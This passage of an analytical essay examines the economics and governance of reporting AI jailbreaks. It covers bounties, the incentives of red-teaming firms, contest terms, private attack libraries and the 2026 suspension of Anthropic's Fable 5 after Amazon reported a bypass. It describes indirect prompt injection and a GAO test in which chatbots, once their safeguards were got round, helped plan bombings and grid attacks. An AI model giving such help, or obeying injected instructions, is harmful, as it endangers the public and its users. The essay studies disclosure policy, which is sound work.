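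The developer could instead bargain privately with the person who wants more, but others would learn to hold out for more too. Anthropic's rules for ordinary software flaws forbid researchers to demand payment as a condition of disclosing one, and a researcher who makes threats loses the company's promise not to sue. These rules discourage extortion, but they also leave a researcher who has a better offer elsewhere with no legitimate way to ask the developer to match it.

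Most developers therefore have more to gain from people who would never sell to a broker, many of whom now post their jailbreaks online or do nothing with them. The low elasticities suggest that a moderate payment is enough for many of these people and that doubling it would add few reports. Other obstacles may matter more than the size of the payment. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers in which nearly a quarter said they had kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could probably get more jailbreak reports just by accepting them and paying something.

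A much larger bounty makes sense when a universal jailbreak could help someone cause mass deaths and the model's developer has already searched hard for one and found nothing. Professionals are the most likely to find one, and they seem to respond to pay. If such jailbreaks are rare, the developer will seldom have to pay, so even a $1 million bounty might cost little. If several people claim the money in the first month, the developer will learn that its safeguards are much weaker than it thought.

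## What commercial red-teaming firms gain from each choice

Red-teaming firms attack AI systems with the owners' permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. They earn money in several ways, and each gives them a different reason to publish a jailbreak, report it privately or keep it for themselves.

| What the firm sells | Who pays | What helps the business |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a model | The model's developer | Silence about the client's failures |
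| Filters and monitoring tools | Companies that use AI | Publicity, especially if it is alarming |
| Contests | Sponsors, often developers | Published results that attract sponsors and contestants |
| Repeat tests, or access to a collection of attacks | Developers and other customers | Attacks that nobody else has |

Some firms sell several of these. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company, lists three products in its *Latest News*: Shade, which attacks models automatically; Cygnal, which monitors AI systems in use; and Arena, which hosts contests. 0DIN's early-access feed belongs in the last row of the table.

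### Developer contracts and silence

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. OpenAI still mentioned the testing in its system card for GPT-4. METR later asked people not to say that it had "audited" either model.

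The agreements let a developer tell the public that outsiders had tested its model, but barred the outsiders from disclosing the results, whether good or bad. A developer can then quote whichever findings it likes.

Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024) require the company and its customers to keep each other's confidential information secret for five years, and trade secrets for longer. If a jailbreak counted as confidential information, five years would be about 40 times as long as CERT/CC's usual embargo. Gray Swan may publish combined statistics that don't identify a customer. These terms cover its online services, and a large developer has probably negotiated its own.

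Developers also want results they can show to others. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* says they can cite the firm's findings in system cards, safety reports and regulatory submissions, where developers would rather report good results than bad ones. But a tester that never finds anything is of little use to them, because attackers may find the flaws it missed after launch. Developer contracts therefore give a firm a stronger reason to keep its findings private than to stop looking for flaws.

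### Defensive products and alarm

A firm that sells protection, by contrast, has a commercial reason to publicize jailbreaks. HiddenLayer, for example, used its 2025 bypass to promote the kind of security tools it sells. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announces a $100,000 contest in attacking AI agents and, on the same page, promotes the company's product for detecting such attacks.

Gray Swan has used similar language. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and reports that "no model came out clean".

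Claims about a model's resistance to jailbreaks can be true but misleading. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. The first model's developer could say that it resisted 99.7% of attacks, while a security company could say that every model failed. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 against the most resistant model would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer banned them first. A customer needs to know both the success rate and how many attempts an attacker is likely to get.

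### What different testers publish

Firms that sell tools or automated tests tend to publish techniques. Haize Labs, a New York start-up, published a paper in 2024 on an automated way to jailbreak leading models. Mindgard, a British firm, published ways to bypass six commercial filters in 2025 after warning the filters' makers. Irregular works closely with developers, and much of what the public knows about its findings comes from the developers' system cards.

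FAR.AI's leaderboard instead compares developers by the number of universal jailbreaks found in their models. FAR.AI is a nonprofit with no shareholders, but it still wants attention. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), advertised a "hundredfold gap" between developers' safeguards. FAR.AI also tests models for several developers before release, so it may be ranking some of its own clients.

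### Who owns the testers

Security companies have bought several AI testing firms. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and F5 announced purchases of Protect AI, Lakera and CalypsoAI, respectively. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI products. A security company can profit from bad news about any model, but a developer that owns a testing firm would prefer the bad news to be about its rivals.

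A developer can also own part of a firm that assesses a competitor. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and that OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire.

Gray Swan raised $40 million from investors led by the venture capital firms Wing and Madrona. None of the investors it names is a leading model developer, but Zico Kolter, a co-founder, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee.

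### Gray Swan's contest of October 2026

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched Arena with its largest contest so far. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, and that Gray Swan planned to add scenarios weekly until 2 November. Gray Swan's first contest, in autumn 2024, offered $40,000.

The contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, sought indirect prompt injections rather than universal jailbreaks. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page, to try to take control of the agent. The victim is often the developer's own customer, so developers have a stronger commercial reason to pay for these attacks than for jailbreaks. Arena has also collected jailbreaks under the same general terms.

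Under those terms, contestants keep any copyright but grant Gray Swan "and its partners" an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use and share each entry for any purpose. The terms don't define "partners", though the sponsors are the obvious candidates. Gray Swan could also show the attacks to a security company or publish them. Contestants may not share a jailbreak until Gray Swan has awarded all the prizes, unless a contest sets its own rule. It is unclear whether the October contest had stricter rules.

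An earlier contest, Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, had more detailed rules. It ran in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes from AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Contestants had to keep their attacks private until 30 days after it ended. This is much less restrictive than the private biological bounties, whose terms have no end date. But the 30 days ran out whether or not the developers had fixed anything, so contestants were apparently free to publish attacks that still worked.

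Gray Swan hid the models' names and could disqualify anyone who tried to identify the models. This made it hard for contestants to favor a sponsor, but it also meant that a contestant who found a serious flaw couldn't warn the developer or check the fix. British and American government experts helped calibrate the judging and heard appeals, so the sponsoring developers did not grade attacks on their own models.

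Most attacks earned very little. One $15,000 pool would have paid $5 per successful attack if contestants had produced 3,000 of them. The first person to make a model misbehave in every way on a week's list won an extra $300, while OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology. The tasks aren't equivalent, because a contestant could use a different attack for each item on the list, but the sponsors still got a large and varied collection of attacks cheaply.

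Contestants may hope to earn more later. Gray Swan promises that *Proving Ground*, its series of weekly challenges, will give them a public track record that can lead to well-paid security work. Kahn reports that Gray Swan invites top performers to join real testing projects. The firm also runs private arenas for developers, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes test models without their usual safeguards. The public contests therefore help the firm recruit people whose later findings the public may never see. Recruitment matters more as the work gets harder. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, says that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

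Contests can be much more open. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes one that ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and was meant to produce data for other researchers as well as Microsoft. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) then released the attacks as a public dataset in *LLMail-Inject*. The paper's co-authors include people from HiddenLayer and Trend Micro, so outsiders received academic credit for their work. Anyone can study the data, but developers can also train on it, which makes it less useful for testing later models.

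### Private libraries of attacks

Gray Swan avoids that problem by keeping its test items private. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes scores for named models on 17 sets of tests and uses the public contests to find attacks. By early December 2026 the company had run 19 contests, recorded 8.5 million conversations and paid more than $1 million in prizes.

Transluce withholds some of its prompts for much the same reason. A private collection also lets a tester compare new models with old ones and check whether a fix still works after an update.

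Firms that keep their attacks private cannot fully hide them from developers, however. When a firm tests a hosted model, its attacks pass through the developer's servers, and the developer may be able to find them in its records. A private library is therefore hidden more reliably from the public and rival developers than from the company whose model is being tested. Firms could reduce this problem by using new attacks for each test or by getting developers to agree not to train on the test traffic.

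Old attacks can remain useful for a long time because some of them work on models they weren't written for. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about an Arena contest that produced more than 60,000 policy violations, puts this transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model. If a thief steals 10 attacks, and each has an independent 15% chance of working on a particular new model, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will work. Better defences may have lowered the rate since then, but a thief could also steal far more than 10.

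A private library therefore has some of the dangers of a government stockpile. An employee could copy it, as Peter Williams copied Trenchant's exploits, and developers might not know which attacks to look for. The danger is smaller if the firm has already shared the attacks with every affected developer. Contest sponsors presumably receive them, but it is unclear whether a developer that pays Gray Swan nothing can see the attacks that broke its model.

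Nobody outside a red-teaming firm decides when it should retire an attack. Once a year, American officials have to reconsider each software flaw they keep, but no comparable rule appears to apply to private collections of jailbreaks. A firm has little reason to give up an attack that still helps distinguish strong models from weak ones. It could adopt its own rule, under which it would give each attack to the affected developers immediately, keep it for retesting for a fixed period, and then ask an outside reviewer whether to publish it, destroy it or keep it longer. The reviewer would have to consider that an old attack may work indefinitely on downloaded models.

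Firms that sell defences can also train their own products on a private library. The 2025 contest promised contestants that Gray Swan would not do this with their attacks, but Gray Swan's general terms contain no such promise. In December 2026 the company added a result labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", one of its product names, to its public scores. A customer comparing that result with others would want to know whether the product's developers had seen the test.

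### Whether payment changes what testers report

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have measured whether payment changes what AI testers report. Comparing the results of paid and unpaid testers wouldn't be enough, because their methods can differ as much as AISI's and FAR.AI's did on GPT-5.5. A better study would give two groups the same model, methods and time, have the developer choose and pay only one, and ask outsiders to compare each group's report with its full records.

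Gray Swan's publications offer weak evidence against favouritism. The paper on the 13-model contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had 31 authors, 17 of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Those companies had an interest in how the paper described their models, but Gray Swan still announced that every model had failed.

Gray Swan's scores also don't simply follow sponsorship. Google DeepMind helped pay for the October contest and OpenAI isn't among the sponsors Kahn names, but Google's Gemini 4 Neon did worse than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's tests. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini and 1.4% against Astra, and those for biological weapons succeeded 6.2% and 2.9% of the time. The difference is probably real, despite the possible conflict of interest from Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board, because FAR.AI had separately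 found OpenAI's safeguards much stronger than Google's in earlier models.

Research on other industries gives more reason for concern, but only by analogy. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The credit rating agency S&P began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1974, and its ratings then rose relative to those of Moody's, which had already switched.

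Biased AI testing could be harder to detect than biased pollution audits. Somebody else can check whether a pollution reading is correct, but a failed search for a jailbreak is harder to check because the tester might have been unlucky, short of time or not very interested in succeeding.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's independence. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is the main attempt to set rules for this work. Transluce states on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum, and dates the standard to 4 December 2025.

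Under AEF-1, a developer may not have organisational or financial control over its evaluator. The evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including any stake held in it by the developer's competitors. It must also publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities it finds. This policy would let a finder or customer learn in advance what a firm does with jailbreaks, although Transluce's own policy makes an exception for binding non-disclosure agreements.

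Bak-Coleman thinks the standard has serious gaps. Its checklist covers whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently did or are about to. One person who helped METR assess Anthropic in November 2026 was discussing a job at the company, and METR could still answer "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR hadn't hidden it. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

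Another gap may matter more for commercial firms. An evaluator can satisfy every ownership rule and still worry that an unflattering report will lose it the next contract. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with future access being used as leverage in this way.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that Gleave signed, goes further for evaluators who work inside a developer. Its conditions include funding that continues after unflattering findings, limits on non-disclosure agreements and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. They would also bar evaluators from being paid according to their findings or having "other significant commercial business" with the developer. A firm that sold the developer defensive software would probably fail the last condition. A firm that sold only tests might meet it, and the letter doesn't address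 contests sponsored by the developer.

The letter links to three early adopters of AEF-1: Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. All three are nonprofits, so their adoption is weak evidence that the standard can restrain a company with products to sell.

### Pooled funding and independent grading

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an arrangement closer to the one in Gujarat. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from participating developers, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would no longer pick their testers, so a firm would have less to fear from reporting bad results. But participation would be voluntary, so developers that expected bad results could stay out unless customers or regulators expected them to join.

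Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party to grade jailbreaks because developers gain from understating their severity. A firm that sells filters can gain from overstating it, so the grader would need to be independent of both, and should not sell tests or defences to the companies whose jailbreaks it grades. That could exclude many of the people who know the subject best. One compromise, based on the 2025 contest, would be for government experts to set the standard and hear appeals while a company handles routine cases.

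Neither remedy would stop a red-teaming firm from building a private library of jailbreaks, because a firm with secure funding would still want unusual attacks for its next job. Whoever pays the firm could require it, as a condition of payment, to send each universal jailbreak by a fixed date to every affected developer, including those that aren't its customers.

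## What happened when a jailbreak report reached the US government

Testers normally report a jailbreak to the model's developer. In June 2026, senior American officials also learned of one, and about a day later Anthropic took its two newest models offline. The jailbreak doesn't appear to have been universal, so the case is better evidence about how a government may react to a report than about universal jailbreaks.

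### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials hadn't objected. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and private testers had taken part in thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

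Amazon's researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to give security help it was supposed to refuse. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

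It isn't clear why Amazon was testing Fable 5. Politico's account, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), quotes a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked for feedback. At least five other companies called officials about the model, according to Axios.

On Friday, officials had the NSA look at Amazon's findings, then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

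American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export, even inside the United States, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Officials apparently intended this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him the order meant the model couldn't stay available.

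### Whether Anthropic heard before the government

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" before Jassy spoke to officials, but they don't say who told them. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* also says that Amazon reportedly went to Anthropic first. But Kahn (2026), writing three days before Herrera and Nolan, said it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

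Anthropic's statement of 12 June gives their version some support. Anthropic said that the government had provided only "verbal evidence", but that Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. If both are true, Anthropic probably got the report from someone other than the government, and Amazon is the most likely source. However, The Atlantic calls the document "the White House's report" in a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

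Amazon therefore probably told Anthropic first, but neither company appears to have published the date. Anthropic can't have had much notice, because Jassy raised the matter two days after the launch. Even on the account most favorable to Amazon, Anthropic had much less than the 45 days CERT/CC typically allows. There is also no sign that the companies agreed on an embargo.

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

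David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon had to be serious. He also thought Anthropic was inconsistent, since it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

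A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic denied any begging and said the company received only a 90-minute deadline, with no details of the threat. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking who says Anthropic's first answer was no, and a source close to Anthropic who denies that the company refused to resolve the issue.

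Some of this disagreement comes from treating "fix" and "withdraw" as one request. Politico reported that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, so Sacks seems to be right that Anthropic declined to withdraw it voluntarily. There is much less evidence that Anthropic refused to fix it. The company later spent about two weeks reviewing the report and training a new classifier, which it could not have done in 90 minutes.

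Mowshowitz thought the officials' technical case was nonsense, but he also thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued with them. He believed the White House needs to be able to demand this in an emergency. Anthropic accepted that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to use a fair and transparent legal process. The company warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop launching new ones.

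The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch, after a dispute over which foreign organisations could use Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* offered another explanation, that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't mentioned this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak, and Mowshowitz cites later reporting that the story confused the jailbreak with an incident from weeks earlier.

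In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Amazon's report may therefore have set off a decision that some officials already favoured.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic's main defence was its comparison with weaker models, in which even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced the demonstration of an attack.

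Katie Moussouris, who seems to be the only outside expert to have read the report, reached a similar conclusion in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they planted flaws themselves. Fable 5 refused an open request to look for security problems but did related work that defenders do every day. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into test scripts. Moussouris didn't consider this a bypass of the safeguards.

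Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, although she told The Atlantic that it wasn't paying her. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, but she said the colleagues who signed it with her hadn't read the report. Their signatures show how much they valued the models but do little to support her assessment of the evidence.

One reasonable argument for the officials' view is that Amazon's demonstration used easy targets, so it didn't establish the most that somebody could do with the technique. Mowshowitz, who doesn't accept this argument, proposed testing it by trying the technique on real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found flaws that weaker models missed. If Fable 5 found those flaws too, the officials were right to worry. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and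 after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but that is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion.

### The repair and Anthropic's promises

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without an agreement, though negotiations later resumed. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

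Anthropic's fix was the classifier, which it says blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did manage to block the technique, but this weakened the model for defenders roughly as she had expected. The day after Fable 5 returned, she complained in a post that defenders were still being slowed down.

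The security benefit is less certain. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, and in Anthropic's tests that model found the same flaws. If those tests were sound, the repair barely reduced what attackers could do. The repair would matter more if the technique could also have unlocked something only Fable 5 can do, which Mowshowitz's test would check.

Besides promising to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test its new safeguards and join the clearinghouse, Anthropic made three other commitments to the government:

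- It will show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them.
- Before releasing a model that advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, with staff to help them test.
- It will provide computing power for government testing and research.

It said it would set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and would start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

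These promises don't define a "significant" jailbreak or set a deadline for telling officials. The severity scale Anthropic drafted with its partners could supply the definition. The promises also don't include asking the finder's permission, so anyone who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic in confidence should now assume the government may hear about it.

### Why a private report had such large effects

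Amazon's private warning reached officials who couldn't repair the model but could stop people from using it. As a result, people lost access to a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of users. A private report can therefore have drastic consequences, although people who argue about disclosure usually treat it as the cautious alternative to publication.

They could also act quickly. Kessler told the committee that Lutnick's letter didn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. An equities review of a single software flaw can take longer and involve more agencies.

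Someone who wants to tell the US government about a jailbreak would probably do better to start with CAISI, which has technical staff and already works with developers. The report should include a test of whether weaker models can do what the jailbroken model did. Anthropic had to argue that they could in hurried calls with cabinet officials, who weren't persuaded.

### Amazon's motives

Amazon had a lot to lose from harming Anthropic. It has invested $13 billion in the company since 2023 and plans to invest as much as $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter. These figures make deliberate sabotage unlikely, but Amazon also competes with Anthropic in AI and has reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. Amazon says only that governments often ask for its advice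 on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

Other people can repeat the test, so bad motives wouldn't make the finding false. Motives matter more for choices such as whom to tell first, how alarming to make the finding sound, and whether to mention that other models behave the same way. The public can't judge how Amazon made those choices because it hasn't seen the report. The other companies that called officials are even harder to assess because Axios doesn't name them. Officials could at least ask anyone who reports a competitor's jailbreak to disclose their financial interests and say when they told the developer.

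### Whether finders and developers will be quieter or quicker

The suspension gave developers a strong reason to respond faster, and Anthropic's new monitoring team and open reporting programme suggest that it did. But developers may also tell the government less, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warns in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026). They could also search less hard for jailbreaks, or rate the ones they find as minor.

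Officials have continued to pressure companies. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government. This threat could work like the threat of publication in Schneier's account of software, but it is harder to limit to the vendor, because a suspension would hurt customers too, while publication embarrasses the vendor.

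Finders may also disclose less. Pliny withheld a technique in July and gave fear of bans as one reason, the clearest sign so far that the suspension changed a finder's behavior. Nobody appears to have counted jailbreak reports from before and after June, so it is unknown whether other finders reacted the same way.

### Other jailbreaks that governments knew about

Governments have learned of more powerful jailbreaks without anyone suspending a model:

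| Model | What testers found | How a government learned of it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | A universal jailbreak | US and British government testers were working with Anthropic | Anthropic restructured its safeguards |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | A narrow bypass | Amazon told US officials two days after launch | Anthropic withdrew the model for almost three weeks |
| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks | British government testers found them before launch | OpenAI blocked the specific attacks and launched the model |
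| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, 2026 | Help with planning physical attacks | US investigators tested the chatbots in secret | The companies said they would keep improving safety |

The most striking comparison is with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched about a week after Fable 5 came back. But its testers were working with OpenAI before the launch, so the company could fix problems without withdrawing a model from users. An administration official had also told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't reach Mythos's level.

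The last case became public in November 2026, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, released its *Artificial Intelligence* report on covert tests from that spring. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. Their prepared prompts failed, but common ways of getting around safeguards worked on all four chatbots, in under 12 hours each. Two chatbots helped plan a bombing, and two helped plan an attack on the electrical grid. After specialists, including a bomb squad commander, reviewed the results, GAO judged that someone could probably carry out the plans.

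OpenAI replied that only three of the 325 ChatGPT responses it reviewed fell short of its current policy. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the companies generally promised further improvements. Senators began planning hearings, but as of early December no agency appears to have restricted any of the four products.

GAO's findings were arguably more alarming than Amazon's, since they involved plans to kill large numbers of people. But GAO can't impose export controls, and the companies had changed their products by the time it published. GAO also withheld the techniques and didn't say which chatbot had produced which plan. Not identifying the chatbots made it hard for officials to single out one company, but it also kept customers from learning which chatbot had given the most dangerous help.
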